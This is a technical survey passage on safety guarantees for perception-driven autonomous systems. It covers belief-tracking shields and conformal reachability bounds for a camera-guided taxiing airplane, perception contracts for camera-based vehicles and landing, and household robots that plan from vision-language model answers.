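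Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states and an airplane that does not move. The probability of state 1 starts somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then produces a report that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is lowest if the starting probability was 0.4, the report was as unlikely as possible in state 1, and it was as likely as possible in state 2:

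(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 = 7/13 ≈ 0.54

The opposite extremes give 27/31, or about 0.87. Suppose an action is safe only in state 1, and the shield permits an action only if the probability that it is safe is at least β. The shield uses the lower figure, so it permits the action if β is 0.5 and blocks it if β is 0.6. A shield that used the middle of each range would calculate 0.73 and permit the action in both cases.

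Combining reports over time helps. If the network produces the same report again, the lower figure rises to about 0.67, and the shield allows the action at a threshold of 0.6. But the calculation assumes the two reports are independent. If a shadow caused both, the second adds almost no evidence, and the resulting figure is too high.

The set of possible beliefs quickly becomes complicated as the number of states grows. Scarbro and Mangal therefore keep only the lowest and highest possible probability of each state, which they find by solving linear programs. The simplified set contains every belief that fits the data and some that do not. As a result, the shield can block safe actions, but it cannot permit an action that the exact set would rule out.

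### What the interval guarantee is worth

Two numbers determine the guarantee. At every step, the permitted action is acceptable in the true state with probability at least β. An acceptable action keeps the airplane within a chosen set of safe states with probability at least γ. Over H steps, the airplane therefore stays safe with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ

provided that the true error rates lie within the intervals. In Scarbro and Mangal's model of TaxiNet, acceptable actions always keep the airplane safe, so γ is 1. With β = 0.95 and 20 steps, the guarantee is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. This is the same figure that the perfect-perception bound gives for λ = 0.05, since a 5% chance per step of misjudging the state compounds just as a 5% chance per step of failing does.

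| β | Guaranteed chance of not failing | Share of test runs that did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.9% | 56.5% |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 74.5% |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 66.0% |

The test runs did much better than the guarantee because the proof assumes the worst case at every step. A 95% guarantee over 20 steps would require β to be about 0.997. The observed share fell when β rose from 0.90 to 0.95. This may be chance, since each figure comes from 200 runs, or it may be because the shield replaces a blocked action with a random permitted one.

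### Failing less often or getting stuck less often

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on the TaxiNet model. They trained a neural network controller without a shield, using the last ten reports and actions as its input. In each 20-step run, they drew the error rates at random from the intervals. For each shield that uses β, they tried nine values from 0.5 to 0.95. The table shows the setting with the fewest failures for each shield, plus a second setting for the point-belief shield, which tracks a single belief based on the estimated error rates.

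| Shield | β | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.90 | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Interval, with a sample of the possible beliefs | 0.95 | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| Point-belief | 0.95 | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Point-belief | 0.90 | 36% | 1% | 63% |
| Latest report only | 0.95 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Possible states, without probabilities | none | 9% | 91% | 0% |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) presents the last shield in the table, which is designed for agents that cannot observe their full state. The shield tracks which states are possible but ignores how likely they are, so a state with a probability of 0.0001 can block an action just as a state with a probability of 0.49 can. TaxiNet occasionally makes almost every kind of mistake, so nearly every report is consistent with several states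 that need different actions. The shield could not guarantee safety from any starting point, and it blocked almost every run at the first step.

The interval shield has a modest advantage over the point-belief shield. With 200 runs per setting, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 20% to 32%, which slightly overlaps the point-belief shield's 29% to 43%. Choosing the best of nine settings after seeing the results also makes every shield look better than it is. When Scarbro and Mangal searched for the error rates within the intervals that caused the most failures, the gap stayed about the same, at 27% against 37.5%. But in another set of runs, which used similarly unfavorable rates and also varied the width of the intervals, the best failure rates were 27% for the interval shield and 29.5% for the point-belief shield. The point-belief shield got stuck in 0.5% of those runs, compared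 with 19.5% for the interval shield.

Results on three other simulated systems show when the extra work pays off:

- In a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, each report nearly identifies the state. Every shield that the team could run there failed in at most 3% of runs and never got stuck.
- In a grid with obstacles, 50 states share only three possible reports. The interval shield cut failures from 16% to 5.5%, but got stuck in 80.5% of runs instead of 52.5%.
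- In a refueling task with 344 states, the interval calculation was too slow to run. The shield that uses only the latest report did best, completing 97% of runs with β = 0.5.

On the taxiway, the interval shield took 83 milliseconds on average to make a decision, compared with about 9 microseconds for the point-belief shield.

Another way to avoid getting stuck is never to block an action outright. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses noisy sensor readings and the controller's original policy to produce a safer policy, instead of sorting actions into safe and unsafe. The controller can keep moving, but it may still take a dangerous action.

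Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal one, using the simulated images from the 2025 study. The strictest conformal shield, with 99.5% sets, failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. The interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. With 95% sets, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. If errors are independent, a 95% chance at each step gives only about a 36% chance that all 20 sets contain the true state, which may be part of the reason. The conformal shield also uses each image on its own, whereas the interval shield uses the history. The comparison assumed no distribution shift, so it did not test whether the conformal shield would keep its coverage once its own actions changed the images.

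The choice between these shields depends on how bad a failure is compared with getting stuck. Suppose that a completed run has a penalty of 0, a stuck run 1, and a failure c. In the main TaxiNet results, the average penalty per run is 0.36c + 0.01 for the point-belief shield with β = 0.90 and 0.255c + 0.215 for the interval shield, so the interval shield is better if c is above about 2. But an airplane that stays parked always has a penalty of 1, which is lower than the interval shield's once c is above about 3. On the simulated images, the strictest conformal shield is never the best choice, because parking beats it when c is above about 1.2 and the interval shield beats it below that. Running off the pavement is probably far more than three times as bad as stopping and calling a pilot or a tug, so with perception this poor, the best choice by this measure would be not to taxi by camera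 at all.

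## Verifying a vision-based controller under a bound on perception error

The TaxiNet calculations depend on how often the network makes each mistake. Engineers can instead assume a limit on how wrong perception can be, and prove that the system stays safe under every error within that limit. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write perception as

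y = g(x) + v

Here x is the true state, g(x) is the quantity the network should estimate, such as a car's distance from the center of its lane, and y is the estimate. The error v includes the effects of the camera, the lighting and the network, so a verifier only needs a bound b on the size of v and doesn't have to model images.

### Computing every state the system can enter

Reachability analysis starts from a set of starting states. For each one, it computes every estimate that the bound allows, every command the controller could issue in response, and every state that could follow. These next states form the starting set for the next step. If no set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps analyzed.

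Suppose that a car 1.8 m wide drives in a lane 3.6 m wide, so it stays in the lane as long as its center is within 0.9 m of the lane's center. Let x be its distance to the right of the center in meters. At each step, the controller moves the car back by half of the perceived distance:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ½yₖ = ½xₖ − ½vₖ

If the car is at most r from the center and the error is at most b, the next distance is at most ½r + ½b. The table shows the farthest the car can be from the center if it starts within 0.4 m:

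| Step | Error at most 0.2 m | Error at most 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 m | 0.40 m |
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.70 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 0.85 m |
| 3 | 0.225 m | 0.925 m |

The reachable set shrinks under the small error bound, but under the large one it grows until it crosses the 0.9 m limit at the third step, and the proof fails. The car would stay in its lane forever under any error bound up to 0.9 m.

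The car reaches 0.925 m only if the network estimates its position a full meter too far left three times in a row. A model that draws a new error at every step would assign this a very low probability, but reachability analysis allows for it. The analysis therefore covers cases such as a shadow that causes the same mistake repeatedly, which the TaxiNet model did not. However, a single implausible sequence of errors can make the proof fail.

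The sets in this example are exact. For a realistic vehicle, exact sets are too complicated to calculate, so verification tools compute somewhat larger sets that are sure to contain the true ones. The excess accumulates from step to step, so a failed proof doesn't mean the system is unsafe.

### Measuring the bound

Engineers can use conformal prediction to measure a bound b on a vision network's error that holds with a chosen probability, although nobody can prove that the error will never exceed, say, 20 cm. They record many runs, take the largest error in each run as its score, and use a high quantile of the scores as b. Scoring whole runs reduces the number of runs needed. If engineers instead calibrated each of 90 steps separately and wanted 95% confidence in the whole run, the usual union bound would require each step's bound to hold with 99.94% probability, which takes at least 1,799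 runs.

A single bound for all states is often too loose, because perception may be poor in only one part of the state space. Suppose the error in the lane example is at most 0.2 m on open road and 1 m in a short tunnel. The proof fails if it uses 1 m everywhere. If the car is in the tunnel only for the second step, the limits for the three steps are 0.30 m, 0.65 m and 0.425 m, and the proof succeeds.

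*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a car with a weak engine must first roll up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. One neural network estimates the car's position from an image, and a second sets the thrust using that estimate and the car's true velocity. Access to the true velocity makes the problem easier than control from images alone.

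The researchers simulated 4,000 runs and reserved half for testing. They used 500 of the others to divide the track into regions and 1,500 to calculate an error bound for each region. To keep 95% overall confidence, they split the permitted 5% failure probability equally among the regions. With seven regions, each bound can fail in about 0.7% of runs, so if every run passes through a region, that region's bound is the tenth-largest of 1,500 scores. Using more regions allows a closer fit, but each bound must then hold with higher confidence.

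A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, chose the boundaries. It gave more weight to errors early in a run, because uncertainty at the start spreads through all the later steps. The researchers also compared their bounds with ones that vary over time instead of over the track, using a method that Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues published in 2024:

| Error bounds | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
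|---|---|---|
| One for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 seconds |
| Varying over time | 0.225 | 1,044 seconds |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 seconds |
| Seven optimized regions | 0.115 | 5,249 seconds |

With a single bound, the verifier could at worst narrow the car's position only to about half of the 1.8-unit track. Seven optimized regions cut that uncertainty by nearly 90%. The placement of the boundaries matters, since five equal regions gave a much larger reachable set (0.520) than four (0.230). The regions also slow the analysis, because the verifier has to follow each side separately when the reachable set straddles a boundary, and these branches multiply.

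Geng and colleagues extended the method by letting regions have different failure probabilities and merging similar branches. On Mountain Car with a wider range of starting positions, their reachable sets had a total size of 4.360 over the 90 steps, compared with 5.508 for the best time-based bounds. The computation took 256 hours instead of 48.

They also tested a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to turn a corner. The size of the reachable set determines how far from the walls the car provably stays. The best regional bounds guaranteed 21.1 cm and the best time-based bounds 20.0 cm, both with 95% confidence. The gain is small, and a version with only four regions guaranteed just 16.6 cm. Most of the large errors occurred near the corner. Because the car's throttle is constant, it probably reaches the corner at a similar time in every run, so time-based bounds can capture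 most of the same pattern.

Merging branches had a larger effect. With a limit of 300 branches, one version of the proof took 213 hours and guaranteed a distance of 21 cm. Lowering the limit to 25 cut the time to 49 hours but also reduced the guaranteed distance to 9 cm, even though the car and its perception were the same.

### What the 95% refers to

The final guarantee is that, with probability at least 95%, a run stays inside the computed sets at every step. The probability is over random draws of a starting position together with a whole sequence of perception errors. These draws must come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, which the researchers generated with the controller they were verifying. This avoids the circularity in the conformal shield, whose calibration images came from random positions. But if engineers change the controller, they need new calibration runs.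 Waite and colleagues leave calibration with a different controller to future work.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the probability in conformal prediction is over both the calibration data and the new case. The probability that a particular bound holds for a new case therefore depends on which calibration runs the engineers drew. For a single bound computed from 1,500 runs, it will usually be between 94% and 96%.

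As with the runtime monitors, the 95% is an average, here over starting positions. It also applies to a single run, so over 100 runs, about five might break the bounds. The proof does not cover those runs, although many could still end safely. The probability covers only the starting position and the perception errors, so the statement also assumes that the model of the car's movements is correct.

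Waite and colleagues trained the network on images with varying contrast, then added blur to the images in the 4,000 runs. The guarantee still holds under this shift because the calibration runs also contain the blur. A shift between calibration and use can lower the guarantee by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions of runs, so a distance of 0.1 could reduce 95% to 85%. Engineers can restore the 95% with the correction that Zhao and colleagues use for runtime monitors, but they should apply it once to the whole run. If they corrected each of seven regions separately, a shift of even 0.7% would use up a region's entire allowed failure probability and make its bound infinite.

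The dynamics can shift as well as the images. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) address systems for which engineers have a simulator but no equations. They learn a simpler model from simulated runs, compute its reachable set, and use a robust form of conformal prediction to account for the difference between that model and the deployed system.

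### Working backward to a requirement on the network

Engineers can also start from the safety property and calculate how much perception error it allows. In the lane example, the next position must be within 0.9 m of the center, so |x − ½y| ≤ 0.9. The estimate y must therefore lie between 2x − 1.8 and 2x + 1.8. If the car is in the center, any estimate within 1.8 m is acceptable. At the right-hand limit, the estimate can be anything from 0 to 3.6 m, so the network may greatly overestimate the distance from the center but must not place the car left of it. This is the weakest requirement that guarantees safety, because any estimate outside the range takes the car out of its lane. It allows far more errors than the uniform bound of 0.9 m.

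Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) automate this calculation for the taxiing airplane in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They leave TaxiNet out of the model and allow any estimates. An algorithm then finds every sequence of estimates that cannot take the airplane off the taxiway or past the heading limit. In the simplest version, with three position bands and three headings, the model of the controller and the airplane has 99 states and the resulting requirement has 7. With 101 bands, the model has 92,709 states, the requirement has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

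The requirement allows many mistakes because different estimates can lead to the same command. If the airplane is in the right-hand band and heading right, it must turn left immediately, so the network can return any of the three estimates that produce that command: right band and heading right, right band and heading straight, or center band and heading right. If the airplane is centered and heading straight, all nine estimates are acceptable because no single command can cause a failure from there. Over the seven states the airplane can reach, the requirement permits 39 of the 63 possible pairings of state and estimate, whereas perfect perception would use only seven.

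Engineers can test a network against this requirement using labeled images, or use the requirement as a runtime monitor that stops the airplane when an estimate violates it. The monitor has no access to the true state, so Păsăreanu and colleagues derive a version that uses only the sequence of estimates. In the model, an airplane with this monitor never violates either limit, however inaccurate the network is.

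This result depends on how simple the model is. The airplane starts centered and heading straight, and every command has exactly one outcome, so the monitor can calculate the airplane's position from the commands without using the camera. A real airplane faces wind and uneven pavement, and its position would gradually drift away from the calculated one.

Even in the model, the monitor only replaces failures with stops. With TaxiNet's measured error rates, the chance of a stop within the first two decisions is about 8%, which is also the chance that an airplane without the monitor would break a limit. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a stop approaches 100% as the airplane taxis longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

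### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois combines the two directions in perception contracts, which assign each true state a set of permitted estimates. The network's estimates must always fall in the set (conformance), and the system must be safe whichever estimate in the set perception returns (correctness). A larger set makes conformance easier to meet but correctness harder.

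Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues developed this approach for a simulated electric vehicle that follows its lane by camera in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021). They divided the vehicle's positions and headings into cells. In each cell, they used regression to find the network's typical estimate, then calculated the largest circle around that estimate that contained no unsafe estimates. They used the program-analysis tool CBMC to check the controller's actual code, allowing any estimate in the circle in place of the network's output.

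With the finest division, more than 90% of the network's estimates fell inside the permitted circle in several cells, but almost none did near the center of the lane. This happened because the team chose to prove that the vehicle's tracking error never increases. A perfectly centered vehicle has no error, so any misreading that moves it makes the error larger, and the permitted circle shrinks to a point even though the vehicle is in no danger. In the lane example, the same property would cut the permitted error at the center from 1.8 m to zero. An unnecessarily strict property can therefore make an adequate network look unacceptable.

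Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, also search for the conditions under which a contract can hold. They studied a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 km from touchdown. A network locates key points on the runway, and a geometric algorithm calculates the aircraft's position from them. Their program learns a contract from sample images and computes the states the aircraft can reach. If any lie outside the permitted approach path, the program divides the starting positions more finely, removes the lighting conditions in which perception is worst, and tries again.

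After 12 rounds, the program had a contract that was provably correct for the remaining conditions. The program had excluded very dim and very bright light, as well as an unexpected region where overall brightness was normal but sun glare hid the runway markings. In 10 simulated landings under excluded conditions, the aircraft violated the safety requirement eight times. It met the requirement in all 30 landings under permitted conditions, although in one of them it left the computed reachable set.

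That one landing was possible because some estimates fell outside the contract. About 92.4% of the 40,000 sample estimates fell within it. The team chose the sample size so that, with 99.9% confidence, the true share would be at most one percentage point lower. Strictly, this calculation requires samples that the program did not also use to fit the contract. In the 30 landings, which provided fresh data, 98.6% of estimates fell within the contract.

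Even a 98.6% conformance rate is a weak basis for a proof about a whole landing. Each landing involved about 1,000 estimates, so about 14 per landing fell outside the contract on average, and the proof requires all of them to be inside. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share of conforming estimates as a probability that the system is safe, because test conditions may not match real ones. The landing figures show that this reading is a problem even when the conditions match. Waite and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring whole runs. Li and colleagues' method also assumes that the distribution of samples stays the same in use, and they leave the detection of shifts to future work.

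A contract can also help while the system is running. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses one to find all the states that could have produced the current estimate, and the controller then acts as if the vehicle were in the riskiest of them. If the error in the lane example is at most 0.2 m and the estimate is 0.7 m, the car may be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 m from the center, so the controller steers as if it were at 0.9 m.

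The Illinois team tested this in 54 simulated driving scenarios that combined three tracks, six weather conditions and three controllers. The vehicle was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with its real camera software it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in 45. The correction prevented 33 of these failures. In the other 12, the set of possible states sometimes did not contain the true state, because the reversed contract, which the team had learned from data, did not cover every error.

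## Household robots that ask a vision-language model what is true

A controller steering an aircraft along a taxiway needs two numbers from its camera, but a household robot needs many separate facts, such as whether a drawer is open, whether its gripper is empty and which books are on the table. Training a classifier for every fact that could matter in a home would take far too much work, so many researchers ask a general vision-language model instead. Adding a predicate then takes only a new question, but the planner's conditional guarantee depends on dozens of answers about the same image. Engineers also cannot put a small bound on the error, because each yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong.

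### Planning from yes-or-no answers

Merler and colleagues built ViPlan to compare two ways of using such a model. In the first, the model only answers questions, and a classical planner called Fast Downward does the planning:

1. A program lists every predicate that could apply to the objects in view and turns each one into a question with a fixed template. For example, holding(bowl) becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?" The model answers from the current image, and its answers become the initial state.
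2. The planner finds a sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal.
3. Before each action, the program asks the model whether the action's preconditions hold.
4. After each action, the program asks whether the expected effects have occurred.
5. If any answer differs from what the plan predicts, the program throws out the state, asks all the questions again and makes a new plan.

In the second method, the model receives the image, the goal and a list of actions, and chooses the actions itself, with no symbolic planner. The robot carries out one action, and then the model chooses again. The model also receives information about which earlier actions failed.

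The benchmark has 75 blocks tasks and 75 household tasks, each split evenly into three difficulty levels. The blocks tasks use the single-action version of blocks world, with three to six blocks and solutions of 3 to 15 moves. In the household tasks, a simulated robot does chores such as sorting books and cleaning out drawers, which take 4 to 15 actions. Its camera sees only part of the home, so the simulator supplies the true values of predicates out of view, and the direct method gets the same information in words. Merler and colleagues confirmed that a planner given the simulator's complete state could solve every household task.

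They screened 21 open models and ran the best five on four variants of each method. The table shows the average share of tasks solved:

| Method | Blocks: simple | Medium | Hard | Household: simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers questions, planner plans | 67% | 47% | 24% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Model plans directly | 22% | 6% | 1% | 58% | 27% | 18% |

Over all three levels, the symbolic planner scored 46% against 9% in blocks world, but only 5% against 34% in the household. The team also ran two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, for reference and found the same reversal. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made no consistent difference.

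### What direct planning gets from the text

A test with blank images explains part of the reversal. Merler and colleagues took one of the five models, InternVL3.5 38B, and replaced every camera image with a blank one, leaving the text unchanged. Direct planning fell from 16% to 4% in blocks world but stayed at 24% in the household. On the simple household tasks it rose from 44% to 64%.

The model can therefore plan many chores without seeing the home. Putting a bowl in the sink nearly always involves going to the bowl, grasping it, going to the sink and letting go. The text supplies much of the other information needed, such as where hidden objects are and which actions have failed. No such routine exists for an arbitrary pile of colored blocks. With blank images, the question-answering method solved no problems in either domain, because images are its only way to find out what is true.

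Models that plan directly need to perceive less of the kitchen, so the 34% does not show that they perceive it better. The simulator also makes trial and error easier, because it rejects an illegal action and leaves everything as it was. A real robot that tries to grasp a book it is already holding might drop it.

### Which wrong answers matter

In the blocks tasks, an episode can require up to 120 correct answers. If the answers were independent and any mistake ended the task, a model with accuracy a would succeed with probability a¹²⁰:

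| Accuracy per answer | Chance of 120 correct answers |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 98% | 9% |
| 95% | 0.2% |

This explains why a model that does very well on a list of separate questions can still be a poor source of symbols. But the formula does not predict actual results well. On the hard blocks tasks, four models each answered 98% of the questions correctly, and their success rates ranged from far above 9% to slightly below it:

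| Model | All answers correct | "Clear" correct | "On" correct | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 98% | 100% | 95% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 95% | 98% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 95% | 98% | 36% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 98% | 81% | 98% | 8% |

Each solved-task figure comes from only 25 tasks, so the gap between the two GPT models could be chance. The gap between the first and last rows is too large to be chance. The obvious difference between the models in those rows is their accuracy on one predicate, `clear`.

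`clear` matters so much because it is a precondition of the only action, so a wrong answer directly permits an illegal move or forbids a necessary one. The planner uses `on`, which is not a precondition, to predict which block a move will uncover, so a mistake there often shows up later, when the program checks the effects and the answers don't match the prediction.

This is hard to see in the overall accuracy because so few questions are about `clear`. A hard task has six blocks and four columns. Counting only pairs of different objects, the program must ask 6 questions about `clear`, 30 about `on`, 24 about which block is in which column, and 24 about which columns are to the left or right of others. Mistakes in the last 24 do no harm because they are irrelevant to the action. However the blocks are arranged, the correct answer is "Yes" for exactly 12 of the other 60, so a program that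 always answered "No" would be right on 80% of them.

If errors are independent, 81% accuracy on *clear* gives about a 28% chance of getting all six blocks right. Engineers could avoid asking about *clear*, since a block is clear exactly when no other block is on it. The smaller InternVL model answers 98% of questions about *on* correctly, so under the same assumption it would get all 30 right about 55% of the time. That is still low, but changing only which questions the program asks would roughly double the chance of getting every answer right.

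### Vague predicates in the household

The models were much less accurate on household questions. Without step-by-step reasoning, the five main models answered between 46% and 80% correctly, depending on the model and the difficulty. As in blocks world, most of the possible relations between objects are false, so even 80% may be less impressive than it sounds. The models did best on predicates with a clear meaning, such as "holding" and "inside." Even the strongest models scored below 90% on the predicates for "next to," "open" and "within reach."

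Merler and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. How close two objects must be to count as next to each other is partly a matter of interpretation, but the simulator applies an exact rule that is not included in the question put to the model. Some of these errors therefore come from differing definitions of a word, and more accurate vision would not remove them.

The vaguest predicate, whether something is within reach, is also the one the planner uses most. All seven household actions depend on it. The robot must be able to reach an object to grasp it, a shelf to put something on it, and a cabinet to open or close it. To drive to an object, the robot must *not* already be able to reach it. If the model judged reach correctly 90% of the time and each action needed one such judgment, a 15-action task would finish without a reach error about 21% of the time, before counting errors on other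 predicates.

When the robot drives to an object, the planner's rules also treat every other object as out of reach, apart from the contents of an open container it has driven to. If two cups stand side by side and the robot drives to one, the rules predict that the other is out of reach, although both might look close enough in the image. If five other objects are in view and the model independently agrees with the rules 90% of the time on each of the six, all six answers match the prediction only 53% of the time after a perfect drive. When they don't match, the program discards a state that may have been correct and asks the model every question again.

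The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of visible objects. Eight objects give 56 ordered pairs, so "on top of" and "next to" alone require 112 questions. The figure of 120 predictions comes from the blocks tasks, and a household episode probably needs more.

### Checks that repeat the same mistake

The checks in steps 3 and 4 are a form of runtime monitoring and work well against some failures. In a preliminary version of the benchmark, Merler and colleagues made 10% of moves in blocks world fail at random. InternVL3.5 38B still solved 100% of the simple tasks, 88% of the medium ones and 68% of the hard ones, about the same as without failures. When a move fails, the new image shows the block still in its old place, and the program plans again.

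The checks are much weaker against perception errors because the same model answers the questions. The benchmark also runs every model at temperature zero, so a model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. If the model wrongly answers that a red block is clear, it repeats the mistake when the program checks the precondition. The simulator rejects the move and the scene stays the same, so the next round of questions gets the same answers and the planner proposes the same move.

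Merler and colleagues tried to break this cycle by adding a note to the later questions, listing the earlier answers and warning that one was probably wrong. The average success rate barely changed. It was 47% with and without the note in blocks world, and 5% versus 4% in the household.

These repeats are one reason the errors are not independent. One misjudged block can produce the same wrong answer many times in an episode, and each repeat counts as an error, so a model with 98% accuracy may make fewer separate mistakes than the figure suggests. Those mistakes persist, though, which can be worse for a robot than a higher rate of random errors that another look would often correct.

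Varying the question or the viewpoint might help more than repeating the same question. An independent detector would be better still, but two systems can fail on the same inputs, as with the vehicle monitors.

### Errors that become rules

Merler and colleagues gave the planner correct rules for every action, but the robot in *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) has to learn the rules too. It starts with a set of skills, such as picking up an object, and no predicates. It tries out the skills and records an image before and after each attempt. When its current predicates cannot explain why one attempt succeeded and another failed, it asks a large pretrained model to propose a new predicate. The same model then judges from the images whether that predicate was true each time.

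SkillWrapper groups successful attempts that changed the predicates in the same way and turns each group into one rule. The rule's preconditions are whatever was true at the start of every attempt in the group. To deal with perception errors, SkillWrapper discards very small groups as noise and keeps a new predicate only if it helps explain the whole set of attempts.

This filter handles random errors better than persistent ones. Suppose the robot scoops peanut butter from an open jar ten times. If the model misreads the jar as closed before one attempt but correctly reads it as open afterward, that attempt appears to have opened the jar. It is then grouped separately, and the filter removes it. But if a reflection makes the jar look closed in the images from both before and after the attempt, the jar's state appears unchanged, so the attempt stays in the main group. "The jar is open" is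 then no longer true at the start of every attempt in that group, so it is dropped from the preconditions. The planner can now produce a plan that has the robot scoop from a closed jar. If the robot tries this and fails, SkillWrapper may add another predicate to explain the failure, which could correct the mistake.

Yang and colleagues prove that the learned rules approach the correct ones as the robot collects more data, but the proof assumes that the vision-language model labels every predicate correctly. A separate result does not need that assumption, but it shows only that the rules agree with the labels the robot has seen.

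Yang and colleagues also tested soundness directly by giving the planner problems with no solution. A planner with the right rules and a correct description should never return a plan for such problems. In a simulated kitchen, the planner rejected all ten impossible problems, both with rules written by a human expert and with learned rules. On a real robot arm, it rejected only 47% of the impossible problems with the expert's rules and 67% with the learned rules. The two sets of problems differ, but noisier images are a likely reason for the drop.

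Correct truth values were not enough either. In the simulated kitchen, another version of the system received exact predicates from the simulator but could not invent new ones. It solved 22% of the hard problems, compared with 40% for SkillWrapper, and identified only 42% of the impossible problems.

### Planning for several possible states

Yes-or-no answers discard the model's uncertainty. *Robust Visual Planning under Partial Observability and Perceptual Uncertainty* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) presents RoVLaP, a four-step system that keeps the model's probabilities and plans for several possible states at once.

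RoVLaP first asks the model about each predicate and reads its probabilities for "true," "false" and "null," where "null" means the image does not contain the answer. If "null" is the most likely, RoVLaP sets the predicate's probability to 0.5. Otherwise it ignores "null" and rescales the other two to sum to 1. If the model gives 0.72 to "true," 0.18 to "false" and 0.10 to "null," the predicate's probability is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. The "null" option is useful because developers mostly train these models on questions that the image can answer, so a model's confidence about an object behind a closed door may mean nothing.

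Second, it combines the new probability with its earlier belief by multiplying the odds. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. A second view that also gives 0.8 raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. An answer of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1 and leaves the belief unchanged, so the robot keeps its beliefs about a room after leaving it.

Third, RoVLaP turns the beliefs about single predicates into a belief about whole states. It treats the predicates as independent, removes the combinations that the planning rules make impossible, and rescales the rest. Suppose that it gives 0.8 to the robot holding a book and 0.7 to the book being on the table:

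| State | If independent | After removing the impossible state |
|---|---|---|
| Held and on the table | 0.56 | 0 |
| Held only | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| On the table only | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.14 |

RoVLaP then adds states to a set, most likely first, until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the set contains "held only" and "on the table only," which together have a probability of 0.86. To find the set without listing every combination, the program starts from the most likely value of each predicate and changes one value at a time, always taking the most probable remaining combination.

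Fourth, a conformant planner looks for one sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state in the set. After each action, RoVLaP updates its belief from a new image. It replans if the next action's preconditions fail in at least one state in the set, the states it planned for have become too unlikely, or the plan ends without reaching the goal.

### Two chores with a hidden or ambiguous object

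Azran and colleagues illustrate the method on two ViPlan chores, the bowl hidden in a closed cabinet and the book that the robot seems to be holding because of the radio behind its gripper. GPT-4.1 answers the questions. RoVLaP still assigns some probability to the bowl being in the cabinet, so its plan opens the cabinet first. That plan works if the bowl is either in the cabinet or in plain reach.

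In RoVLaP's plan, the robot first places the book on the shelf, then goes to the book, grasps it and places it again. If the robot was holding the book from the start, it takes the book off the shelf and puts it back, which wastes effort but is harmless. The printed plan omits the trips to the shelf.

To allow this plan, Azran and colleagues had to change the planning rules. In the original benchmark, the robot can place an object only if it is holding it, so a conformant planner could not include that action while it was unsure what was in the gripper. In the new rules, the robot can always try to place an object within reach of the target, and the action does nothing if the gripper is empty. This is reasonable for placing an object, but it would not be for an action such as pouring, where trying it in the wrong state makes a mess.

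The paper uses two examples to show how the method can avoid a failure, but it reports no success rates over a set of tasks, so nobody yet knows how much of the gap between 5% and 34% a belief would close.

### Two views that share one error

The figure of 0.94 is right only if the two views give independent evidence. Suppose the model outputs "holding" with probability 0.8 because the radio is behind the gripper, and the robot takes a second picture from the same place. The radio is still there, so the second output was certain to match the first and adds no information. The belief should stay at 0.8.

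Real views are usually somewhere in between. Suppose that half the time the second answer repeats the first, and half the time it is a fresh judgment with 80% accuracy. If the robot is holding the book and the first answer was "holding," the second is also "holding" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the robot is not holding the book and the first answer was wrong, the second repeats the error with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The second answer therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 instead of 4, and the belief rises to 0.86.

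| How the second view relates to the first | Belief after two matching answers |
|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 0.80 |
| Half repeat, half fresh | 0.86 |
| Fully independent | 0.94 |

With a threshold of 0.9, this difference changes the plan. At 0.86, the planner must still allow for an empty gripper. At 0.94, "holding" alone passes the threshold, so RoVLaP plans for a single state, as a system without a belief would. The calculated belief rises with each picture the robot takes from the same spot, reaching 99.9% after five views at 0.8, even if the robot has never touched the book.

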